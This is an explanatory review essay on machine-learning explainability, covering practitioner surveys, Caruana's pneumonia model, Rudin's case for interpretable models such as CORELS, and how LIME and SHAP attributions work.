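The reported benefits may partly reflect who replied. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to fill in a survey about them. Someone who tried SHAP once and gave up had less reason to take part.

Some of the benefits are probably real, though. When an explanation makes a developer suspect a fault, as with the mark in the corner of the photograph, the developer can confirm the fault and fix it without testing the explanation method itself. Of the 34 users, 18 were trying to debug or improve a model, so informal successes like this could account for much of the satisfaction.

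The same reasoning does not apply to the 20 users who wanted to increase trust. A persuasive explanation can increase trust whether or not it is true, and the user would then honestly report that the method had helped.

Users may also be confident without good reason. The best evidence is an older experiment, which Moshkovitz and colleagues cite as a reason to be cautious about their own survey. The two papers share an author, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan.

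### Data scientists who missed planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use explanations to find faults. They planted errors in 1994 US census data used to train a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average. Data scientists often fill gaps in a dataset with the average, and here it made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

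Kaur and colleagues had eleven data scientists at a large technology company explore a dataset and a model trained on it. Six worked with a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other five had SHAP charts of a more complex model. The researchers then asked them about six common problems, most of which had been built into the data, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

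The participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems on average. Four saw something odd about age 38. Only one realised that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who saw the jump at 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

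Some users trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used. This is worrying because almost half of the users in the newer survey chose a method partly for its popularity.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw normal charts. The other half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds gave a favourable rating.

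Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score shown in explanations of single predictions, and only 1.9% accurately described the one in charts of the whole model. Roughly half did not understand the score at all, and many of them mistook it for the model's prediction.

People who used the GAM, an interpretable model, read the charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP, and they doubted the model more when the charts were nonsense. But they still generally thought it was ready to deploy. The nine satisfied users of interpretable models in the newer survey could have made the same mistake.

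In the experiment, the GAM was right in 90.7% of test cases and the more complex model in 90.4%. Contrary to a common belief, the more readable model was no less accurate on this dataset either.

The experiment is limited evidence about users in 2026. Most of the first eleven participants did not know the dataset, and no real deployment depended on their answers. More experienced people read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, and 25 of the 34 users in the newer survey had at least three years' experience. But experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27). Experience offers some protection, but probably not enough to replace testing.

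### Foundations before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field should have agreed on what its methods were meant to achieve before inventing them. They do not ask for a pause in developing methods, and they exempt research on the inner workings of models when it aims at scientific understanding rather than at helping a particular user.

Counterfactual explanations have a clear goal, because a critic can check whether a method has found the smallest change that alters the output. Feature attribution has no such agreed definition, so it is harder to tell which technique is better. Many methods also have settings whose meaning nobody has explained, and nine of the 34 users said they did not know how to choose these settings.

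Researchers should then state which properties an explanation needs for its purpose. Faithfulness is usually one of them. An auditor may also need an explanation that is stable under small changes, while a developer looking for errors may care more about speed.

Researchers often score explanations with automatic measures, such as how few features they mention, without knowing whether a better score helps anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues' most practical idea is to test a measure first, in an experiment where people do a particular task, such as debugging, with different explanations. If people do better with the higher-scoring explanations, researchers can use the score as a cheaper substitute for experiments in later work on that task. If people do no better, the score is not worth optimising.

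Finally, researchers should say what a person can do with an explanation, because revealing a fault to someone who cannot correct it achieves little. A developer can change the training data, while a doctor may only be able to report a problem.

The paper turns these demands into a checklist for authors and reviewers. A paper on explainability should define its goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal, describe a real use and test the method with its intended users. The researchers admit that perhaps no single paper will meet all five.

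The checklist addresses the gaps in the papers better than the users' complaints. Fifteen of the 34 users had trouble explaining results to end users, and 13 struggled to fit the methods into their existing work. Better definitions might help a little, but these are largely problems of communication and engineering. People often choose a method for its convenience, so a well-founded method without good software could go unused.

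### Do the answers to the objections hold?

Moshkovitz and colleagues reply to three objections, including that the field is too immature for foundations. On this view, if many existing methods are broken, it may be wiser to discard them and look for new ones than to build theories around them. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods, and can be goals and tests that future methods have to meet. This is convincing, because researchers cannot know which methods to discard until they can judge them.

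Moshkovitz and colleagues give a weaker answer to the second objection. Critics might say that quick, improvised methods help practitioners now, while foundational work could take years. The researchers reply that solid principles may bring larger and more lasting advances, but they give no example of this from explainability. In their own survey, most users reported benefits from methods that lack these foundations, which gives the critics some support. The researchers can fairly respond that hardly anyone verified those benefits, but that is a reason to test the methods, and testing could start before the theory is ready.

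The third objection is that theory often follows practice. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, advanced for years before anyone could explain why it worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues say the comparison fails because deep learning researchers could measure progress by checking whether a new network made fewer errors on a shared test, while explainability has no such measure.

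This is their strongest reply, but it supports only part of their programme. Deep learning managed without formal definitions because it had good tests. If explainability had equally good tests, improvised methods might work well there too. The researchers nearly say this in their appendix, where they ask what explainability's equivalent would be to ImageNet, the image collection that became a standard test for computer vision. Evaluation seems the more urgent of their demands, and formal definitions matter mainly where a test requires them.

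### What practitioners say in interviews

Earlier interviews suggest that the benefits go mostly to developers. Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, spoke to 36 people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. Several said that explanations help data scientists and specialists improve a dataset together. One approach was to find the features a model relies on and then check the quality of the data for those features more closely.

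Safety engineers generally did not know the methods. Interviewees also disagreed about certification, as the experts in the German-speaking study later did. Some thought a certifier needed only to test the system on hidden data, while others expected certifiers to demand that developers understand their models.

The questions may have encouraged favourable answers. Decker and colleagues guided the interviews with hypotheses such as "XAI improves the development process", and every hypothesis they list describes a benefit of explanations or a need for them. They also mention 50 earlier interviews, which found that developers were increasingly using explanations to trace errors but that nobody else benefited.

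Practitioners interviewed about software quality in general were less enthusiastic. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), only one of 42 interviewees reported using explanations in a live product to make it more trustworthy. Three distrusted explanation tools because the explanations did not always make sense. One of them found that explanations seemed to get worse as a model used more features, and another noticed the same decline as models grew more complex. A fourth practitioner, whose application faced regulatory constraints, preferred an interpretable model.

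These people did not volunteer out of an interest in explainability, which may be why they sound less satisfied than the 34 users. Their view of the field is probably more typical, but both studies are too small to confirm this.

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten described trouble explaining models to people without technical training, and seven complained that there were no standard approaches. Data scientists used SHAP and LIME with technical colleagues but had no comparable method for end users.

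None of the eight groups of challenges in the study is specifically about checking whether an explanation is correct. The practitioners worried far more about whether their audience would understand it. This could explain why so few people test explanations, since a practitioner's immediate problem is solved once the client accepts the explanation.

Nine of the 14 also saw a conflict with security or privacy. One gave the example of a system that detects car insurance fraud. If the insurer explains in detail why a claim looked suspicious, fraudsters can learn how to avoid detection. A more faithful explanation could do more harm here than a vague one, but an honest customer whose claim the insurer wrongly rejected would still need a reason.

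Seven practitioners and two of the experts on the AI Act said that more explainability means less accuracy, but none of them offered measurements.

### Helpful, but not sufficient

The most negative result comes from interviews with people who work with text. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and academics between December 2023 and September 2024. The team contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 agreed to take part, and found the fifteenth through one of those 14. Two of the researchers, Dhaini and Kasneci, also worked on the interviews about the AI Act.

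Eleven of the 15 said their explanation methods were not sufficient for their goals. This is compatible with the survey in which 26 of 34 users reported at least moderate help, because a method can help significantly and still fall short of what someone needs. For example, a developer might find three errors with SHAP but still be unable to explain the model to a client.

The type of data may also matter. All 15 interviewees had used SHAP or LIME, which for text show how much each word contributed to an output. A list of important words may reveal little about how a model interpreted a sentence. These methods also need a lot of computing power, and interviewees considered them impractical for large language models.

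The interviewees most wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, but many used them mainly to justify a model's outputs and win trust. One described the purpose as "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". A company with that aim has little commercial reason to run a test that might show its explanations are wrong.

Some of the experts nevertheless wanted better tests. They proposed shared benchmarks and datasets in which people had written down the reasons for each correct answer. Researchers could then compare a method's explanations with the human ones.

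Such datasets would help to test plausibility, but they could mislead anyone who used them to test faithfulness. A model may reach the right answer for reasons no person would give, and a faithful explanation would then score badly. Planted faults avoid this problem. When Kaur and colleagues changed the ages of the high earners to 38, they knew what the model had learned from the change, so they knew what a good explanation should show.

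## The 2017 debate on whether models must be interpretable

Unlike in the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, nobody knows beforehand what the faults in real data are. Some researchers trust careful testing to find them, while others think a person has to be able to read the model. The two sides debated on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference.

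### What survives of the debate

At the 2017 NIPS debate, Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research argued that machine learning needs interpretability, and Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued that it does not. The programme entry, NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), lists three speakers but has no abstract or transcript. Written accounts hardly mention Simard's argument, and one mentions a fourth speaker.

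datapythonista's *My NIPS write up*, a blog post by a data scientist who attended, links to a video and describes the excitement in the room, but does not report the arguments. Other accounts rely on short quotations from Twitter, which caused at least one misunderstanding. A statistician complained that LeCun had ignored how researchers design drug trials. Another reader replied that LeCun had in fact described trials that proceed in stages and stop if too many patients die.

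The setting probably favoured Caruana. The proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), list him and Simard among the five organisers. The organisers had also written on the symposium's web page, NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that straightforward black-box models would not be enough to make self-driving cars safe.

### The pneumonia model

Caruana used the example of a pneumonia model, whose story Lipton had retold a year earlier. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

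A neural network made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The team was also training a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors the team consulted said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics often went straight to intensive care, and Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they probably noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help faster.

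The team was sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern, though nobody could look inside it to check. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. It might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk if they too had received extra care. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

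In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They trained a GAM, with its separate curve for each feature, and added ten terms for pairs of features. They call the result a GA2M, and it has this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid for two features together, such as age and cancer. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. The function g converts the probability into log odds, a scale on which the contributions add up. Adding one point on this scale more than doubles the odds of death.

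The asthma pattern appeared again, and this time the researchers could delete or redraw it. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. The readable rules of the 1990s had revealed neither pattern, so the team had been right to fear that asthma was not the only problem.

### What a test on held-out data would have missed

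Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are records they kept back during training. Caruana and colleagues held out 4,352 of the pneumonia patients. But the asthmatics among them had presumably received intensive care too, so a model that rated asthma as protective would be right about them. Correcting the model would probably lower its score, so the more dangerous version would do better on the test.

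More records of the same kind would not help, because the test measures how well the model predicts deaths under the care patients received, while the hospital needs to know what would happen if it sent them home. Caruana points out that the same model could be right for an insurer that only wants to predict costs and deaths under existing care, so whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how the prediction will be used.

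People can miss faults even in a readable model. In the experiment by Kaur and colleagues, some participants using a GAM missed most of the planted problems. The doctors in the 1990s could spot the asthma rule more easily because it contradicted something they already knew. They might have missed a false pattern that sounded sensible.

Large models are also hard to check. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, but a second model in the same paper, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000, and nobody is likely to read them all. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much they raised an individual patient's risk and printed the top six for three patients. A doctor could use such a list to question one prediction, but could easily miss a bad pattern among the lower-ranked terms.

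The curves also do not show what causes risk to change. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues guess that retirement may explain the first jump and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently.

### LeCun's case for testing

LeCun reportedly said he would rather have a model that predicts well than one people can interpret. He mainly argued that testing is what matters in the end, and he compared models with drugs. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Researchers test a new drug in stages, starting with animals, and stop the trial early if too many patients die or if the drug clearly works. In reply to the asthma example, he conceded only that testers have to be careful.

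LeCun took a similar view in another dispute at the same conference, after the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that engineers had almost always built things before theorists could explain them. That dispute was about whether researchers understand their methods, not whether a doctor can understand a particular model.

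The comparison with drugs is a good argument for clinical trials, but not for relying on held-out data. In a trial, doctors would act on the model's predictions for some patients and not for others, and researchers would compare the results. This could have exposed the asthma problem, because asthmatics sent home because of its predictions would have done worse. Recording the model's predictions without acting on them would not have exposed the problem, since asthmatics would still have gone to intensive care.

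But a trial reveals this kind of fault by harming patients, and a small one might include too few asthmatics for anyone to notice. Reading the model first takes little effort and puts nobody at risk, but the doctors might overlook something. When a readable model is available, it would therefore be reckless to skip either the reading or the trial.

Tests can also mislead when the cases are badly chosen. In an interview with the news outlet Gulan, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin described a model that supposedly predicted almost perfectly whether an embryo would implant. The test data included many easy cases for which nobody needed AI. Rudin sees this as a reason to use interpretable models, because outsiders can verify them. Such verification helps, but the fault was in the test data, and the same easy cases would have inflated an interpretable model's score too.

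### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for accuracy with a thought experiment on Twitter. He asked people to suppose they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and an AI surgeon that could not explain how it worked but had a 90% cure rate. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

If the figures are right, banning the AI would mean ten fewer cures in every hundred operations. Most patients would probably choose it, with good reason. People already accept treatments that nobody fully understands.

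The example is less helpful for deciding about real systems because it assumes we know the results of using the AI, which are usually in doubt. The AI surgeon's cure rate is based on patients it operated on. The pneumonia network had only an accuracy score on past records, which did not show what would happen if doctors followed its predictions. An average cure rate could also hide a group of patients for whom the AI surgeon is worse than the human, as the pneumonia network might have been for asthmatics.

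Hinton's example also gives a choice of only two surgeons. Rudin would ask whether anyone has tried to build a third that cures 90% of patients and makes decisions people can follow.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which a journal published in 2019, makes the best-known case for using readable models instead. By an explanation, she means a second, simpler model that imitates most of what the black box does. Her argument runs as follows:

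1. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation and throw the black box away.
2. An explanation of a model that really is a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere.
3. If it matches the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%.
4. People who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, so they cannot trust the black box either.

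The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril restates this as a dilemma in which either the explanations are always right and the model is not a black box, or they are sometimes wrong and nobody can trust them. Guillaud (2026) quotes him with approval in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*.

An explanation can be accurate without imitating the whole model, although a simpler imitation must differ from the original somewhere. In the Lending Club simulation, the refused borrower would have got the loan by asking for $16,122 less. The lender can confirm this by entering the lower amount. The statement is exactly true of the model, even though it leaves out almost everything else about it.

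Rudin also objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change to the data may not be the easiest one for the applicant, and the lender rarely knows whether a person would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job. This is a fair criticism of how useful counterfactuals are, but it does not show that they are false.

### Does 90% agreement make an explanation useless?

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications and a simple rule that agrees with its black box on 900 of them. Because the lender has both models, it can identify the 100 cases where they disagree. It could then withhold the rule's explanation in those cases and have a person review them.

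In the other 900 cases the two models agree, but possibly for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a person will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Since race is correlated with both, an imitation could use race to predict the same arrests and give the false explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." This is a stronger argument than the one about the 10%, because comparing the models' outputs can't reveal that the explanation is false.

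Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

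Imperfect explanations can still be worth using. A developer can test a suspected fault directly, so a false suggestion wastes only a little time. A prisoner given a false reason for being refused parole, however, may spend months disputing the wrong thing. An error rate that is acceptable for finding faults can therefore be unacceptable for justifying a decision, which is roughly what most of the certification experts thought.

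Rudin comes close to conceding this. She describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. An interpretable model "or even an explainable model", she writes, would have exposed the problem. In his 2018 talk *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana also proposed training readable models to imitate black boxes, to see what the black boxes had learned.

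The last step of her argument is also weak. A bad explanation is a reason to distrust the explanation, but whether to trust the black box depends on other evidence, such as a good clinical trial.

### Three rules instead of 130 factors

Rudin's main example of a readable replacement is also about predicting arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced the following model from data on Broward County, Florida:

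- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the two models have similar rates of correct and false predictions on the Broward County data. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

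share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS rule out most of them and find the best list in under a minute.

A shorter model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If each of the 130 answers in a COMPAS survey has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one mistake. A defendant can check an age and a count of prior offences much more easily than 130 answers. A judge can also see what the shorter model leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS does not consider that either, but Rudin suspects many judges do not know this.

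COMPAS is a limited example, though, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Her comparison is good evidence against paying for a secret formula, but weak evidence about neural networks that nobody could understand even with full access.

The rules also show that a readable model is not necessarily fair. They treat young men differently from young women, and people may reasonably object to that, but they can at least see it. The two models are equally accurate, but that doesn't show that either is accurate enough to decide whether someone goes to jail.

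### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and criticises the notional graph that DARPA used to justify its programme. Caruana agrees with her about the danger of black boxes, but he said in the 2018 talk that developers often do have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, because the most accurate models are usually not very intelligible.

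Both can find support in the hospital study by Caruana and colleagues. The table gives the AUC of each model on the two tasks.

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many small decision trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

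The GA2M is at least as accurate as LogitBoost on pneumonia and scores 0.0002 lower on returns to hospital. The trade-off between readability and accuracy that appears when only logistic regression and LogitBoost are compared is therefore partly a result of using an old readable model. However, the GA2M for returns to hospital has more than 4,000 terms, so it kept its accuracy by becoming much harder to read.

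Rudin adds that a readable model can improve accuracy, because people notice mistakes in the data and correct them. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. She says that interpreting the results and reprocessing the data helped significantly more, but she gives no figure.

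These results agree with earlier studies of credit and census data, where readable models also lost no accuracy. In 2021 Rudin told an audience that most methods are equally accurate on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns with a meaningful feature in each column. The comparisons behind this claim are persuasive for ordinary credit and hospital records, but they are mostly old and do not include the large pretrained models for tabular data that researchers have developed since.

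Interpretable models are harder to build for images, since a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin and her colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the matching images do not fully explain what the network has learned to count as similar.

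### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin has a theory about why accurate, readable models should often exist. She uses the term "Rashomon set", after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, for all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one. If the best model is right in 74% of cases, for example, the set might include every model that is right in at least 73%.

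Real data are limited and often noisy, so very different models may fit them about equally well. The more models fit well, and the more they differ, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Rudin presents this as a reason to expect a simple model, not as a proof that one exists. Even if many models fit well, all of them could be complicated, and if one is simple, finding it may take a lot of computing.

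The theory fits the evidence fairly well. Whether someone will repay a loan depends on many things that no application form records, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and simple models have a chance of matching it. The theory gives less reason to expect a simple model to match the best models in tasks where they make few mistakes, because it would have to get almost everything right.

Two readable models could be equally accurate but use different features, so a bank could refuse an applicant under one and approve the same applicant under the other. Each model's explanation of its decision would be faithful, but the applicant could still ask why the bank chose that model. Rudin sees the variety of models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them.

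### What a ban would cover

Rudin proposes banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Kayser-Bril makes a similar proposal, but Guillaud quotes him as saying that the obstacle is that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads.

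The milder version seems a better first step than a ban. It would make companies try a readable model, which most people never do, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019). A ban would also need a good way to tell whether two models perform equally well. If regulators compared them on held-out data, a hospital could defend the pneumonia network by showing that it scored higher than a model whose asthma pattern someone had corrected.

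Even the full ban would allow Hinton's AI surgeon, unless someone built an interpretable one that was just as good. Rudin also limits her argument to high-stakes decisions. She told AIhub that black boxes are generally fine for tasks such as labelling photographs of dogs, and that they can be enough when a person can check or correct the output afterwards.

Large language models are the most obvious case without an interpretable alternative. Nobody knows how to build an inherently interpretable one, as Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept. Telling developers to use an interpretable model therefore doesn't help anyone who needs a system that can write and translate text. Researchers are, however, trying to work out what happens inside existing language models.

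But the comparison should be between ways of doing a particular task. A hospital that asked a language model to predict pneumonia deaths from 46 recorded features could use a GAM instead, so Rudin's argument would fully apply. If the hospital wants a summary of a doctor's notes, it has no such alternative, so it must rely on testing and on someone checking the summary against the notes.

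## Rival explanations of one prediction from SHAP and LIME

People who keep a black-box model often explain it with feature attribution, and the best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. Both work on almost any model. They often give features different scores for the same prediction, and sometimes one method counts a feature in favour of the output while the other counts it against. Researchers disagree about whether the methods are defective or just measure different things.

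### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. LIME divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then takes four steps:

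1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case by removing parts at random.
2. It runs each copy through the black box and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

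ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here x is the case, f is the black box and G is the family of simple models LIME can choose from. Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ represents the same copy with a 1 for each part that is present and a 0 for each part that is absent. L is the sum of the squared differences between the black box's output f(z) and the simple model's output g(z′), each multiplied by the copy's weight πₓ(z). Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which for text rules out any explanation longer than a set number of words. "Argmin" means that the explanation ξ(x) is the simple model g with the smallest total of L and Ω(g).

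The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is an adjustable width. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and a copy twice as far away gets 0.02. A larger σ gives distant copies more influence, which can change the explanation even if the model and the case stay the same.

LIME also cannot explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No single patch makes a photograph sepia, so LIME's list of patches cannot explain the label.

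### How SHAP works

SHAP takes its formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute different amounts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's output as the winnings:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

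- φᵢ is the attribution of feature i.
- F is the set of all features, and |F| is the number of features in it.
- S is any set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sum Σ covers every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the output to expect from the model if one knows only the features in S. v(S ∪ {i}) is the output to expect if one also knows feature i.
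- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1.

The last bracket is the difference that learning feature i makes. That difference depends on which features one already knows, so the formula averages it over every order in which one could learn the features. The fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee defend the formula by proving that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions and the average output must add up exactly to the model's output for the case. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution must not fall.

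Calculating SHAP values exactly requires covering every set of features. Twelve features have 4,096 sets and thirty have more than a billion, so software often uses a sample. One such method, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME that gives different weights to altered copies of the case. With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a copy that keeps only one of the original values as much weight as a copy that keeps nine, and 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. LIME would give the copy that keeps one value less weight than the copy that keeps nine, because it is further from the original. This difference probably explains many of the conflicts between SHAP and LIME. LIME describes how the model behaves near the case, while SHAP accounts for the gap between the prediction for the case and the average prediction.

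### One refusal, two valid answers

Two people can also use SHAP on the same prediction and get different numbers. Most models need a value for every feature, so SHAP must fill in values for the features outside the subset S. Drawing these values independently of the known features gives an interventional Shapley value, while drawing only values that fit the known features gives a conditional Shapley value.

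*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with two features that are always equal. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have missed a payment, and the bank has sent a reminder letter to only those applicants. The model ignores the letter and outputs 1, a refusal, for anyone who missed a payment and 0 for everyone else. The average output is 0.5, so for an applicant who missed a payment, the attributions for the missed payment and the letter must add up to the remaining 0.5.

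| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, knowing neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, knowing only the missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, knowing only the letter | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, knowing both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of the missed payment** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Attribution of the letter** | **0** | **0.25** |

Two features can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of ½. In the interventional version, knowing about the letter leaves the payment history random. The letter therefore gets ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, and the missed payment gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. In the conditional version, the letter implies the missed payment. Whichever feature comes first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

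Both answers are valid Shapley values. The interventional value describes what would happen to the output if someone changed one input and left the other alone, so it suits the applicant, who would gain nothing by getting rid of the letter. The conditional value describes how much we learn about the output from knowing a feature. That is more useful to a clerk who can see only the letters and wants to predict the model's decisions.

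This can happen even when the features do not match perfectly. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example in which the strength of the match can vary. If the letter matched the payment record for 90% of applicants, the conditional attributions would be 0.3 for the missed payment and 0.2 for the letter. If the letters were random, the conditional attributions would be 0.5 and 0, the same as the interventional ones.

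### Which version should people use?

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version. A model's inputs cause its output, however they relate to each other in the outside world, so an explanation should measure the effect of setting an input. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and assumed independent features only to make the calculation easier. Janzing and colleagues think the simplified calculation is what SHAP should have been defined as, so they warn other researchers not to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more precisely.

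*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management. The interventional version runs the model on cases that never occur, such as an applicant with a missed payment and no letter. Because the model was not trained on such cases, its outputs for them can produce implausibly large attributions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that restricts the interventional approach to realistic combinations of features.

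*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the variety of versions makes the uniqueness proof meaningless. This is a fair criticism of how people use the proof. The proof shows which formula to apply once someone has chosen v, but the choice of v can decide whether the letter gets half the credit or none.

The main defence comes from Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, whose co-authors include Lundberg and Lee. They argue that which version is right depends on how it is used. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by each version of the Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features, one at a time, with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

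That result was almost guaranteed. In a model that adds up weighted features, a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, and replacing the feature with its average removes that same amount from the model's output. The test confirms that interventional values suit this question, but it isn't evidence about more complicated models.

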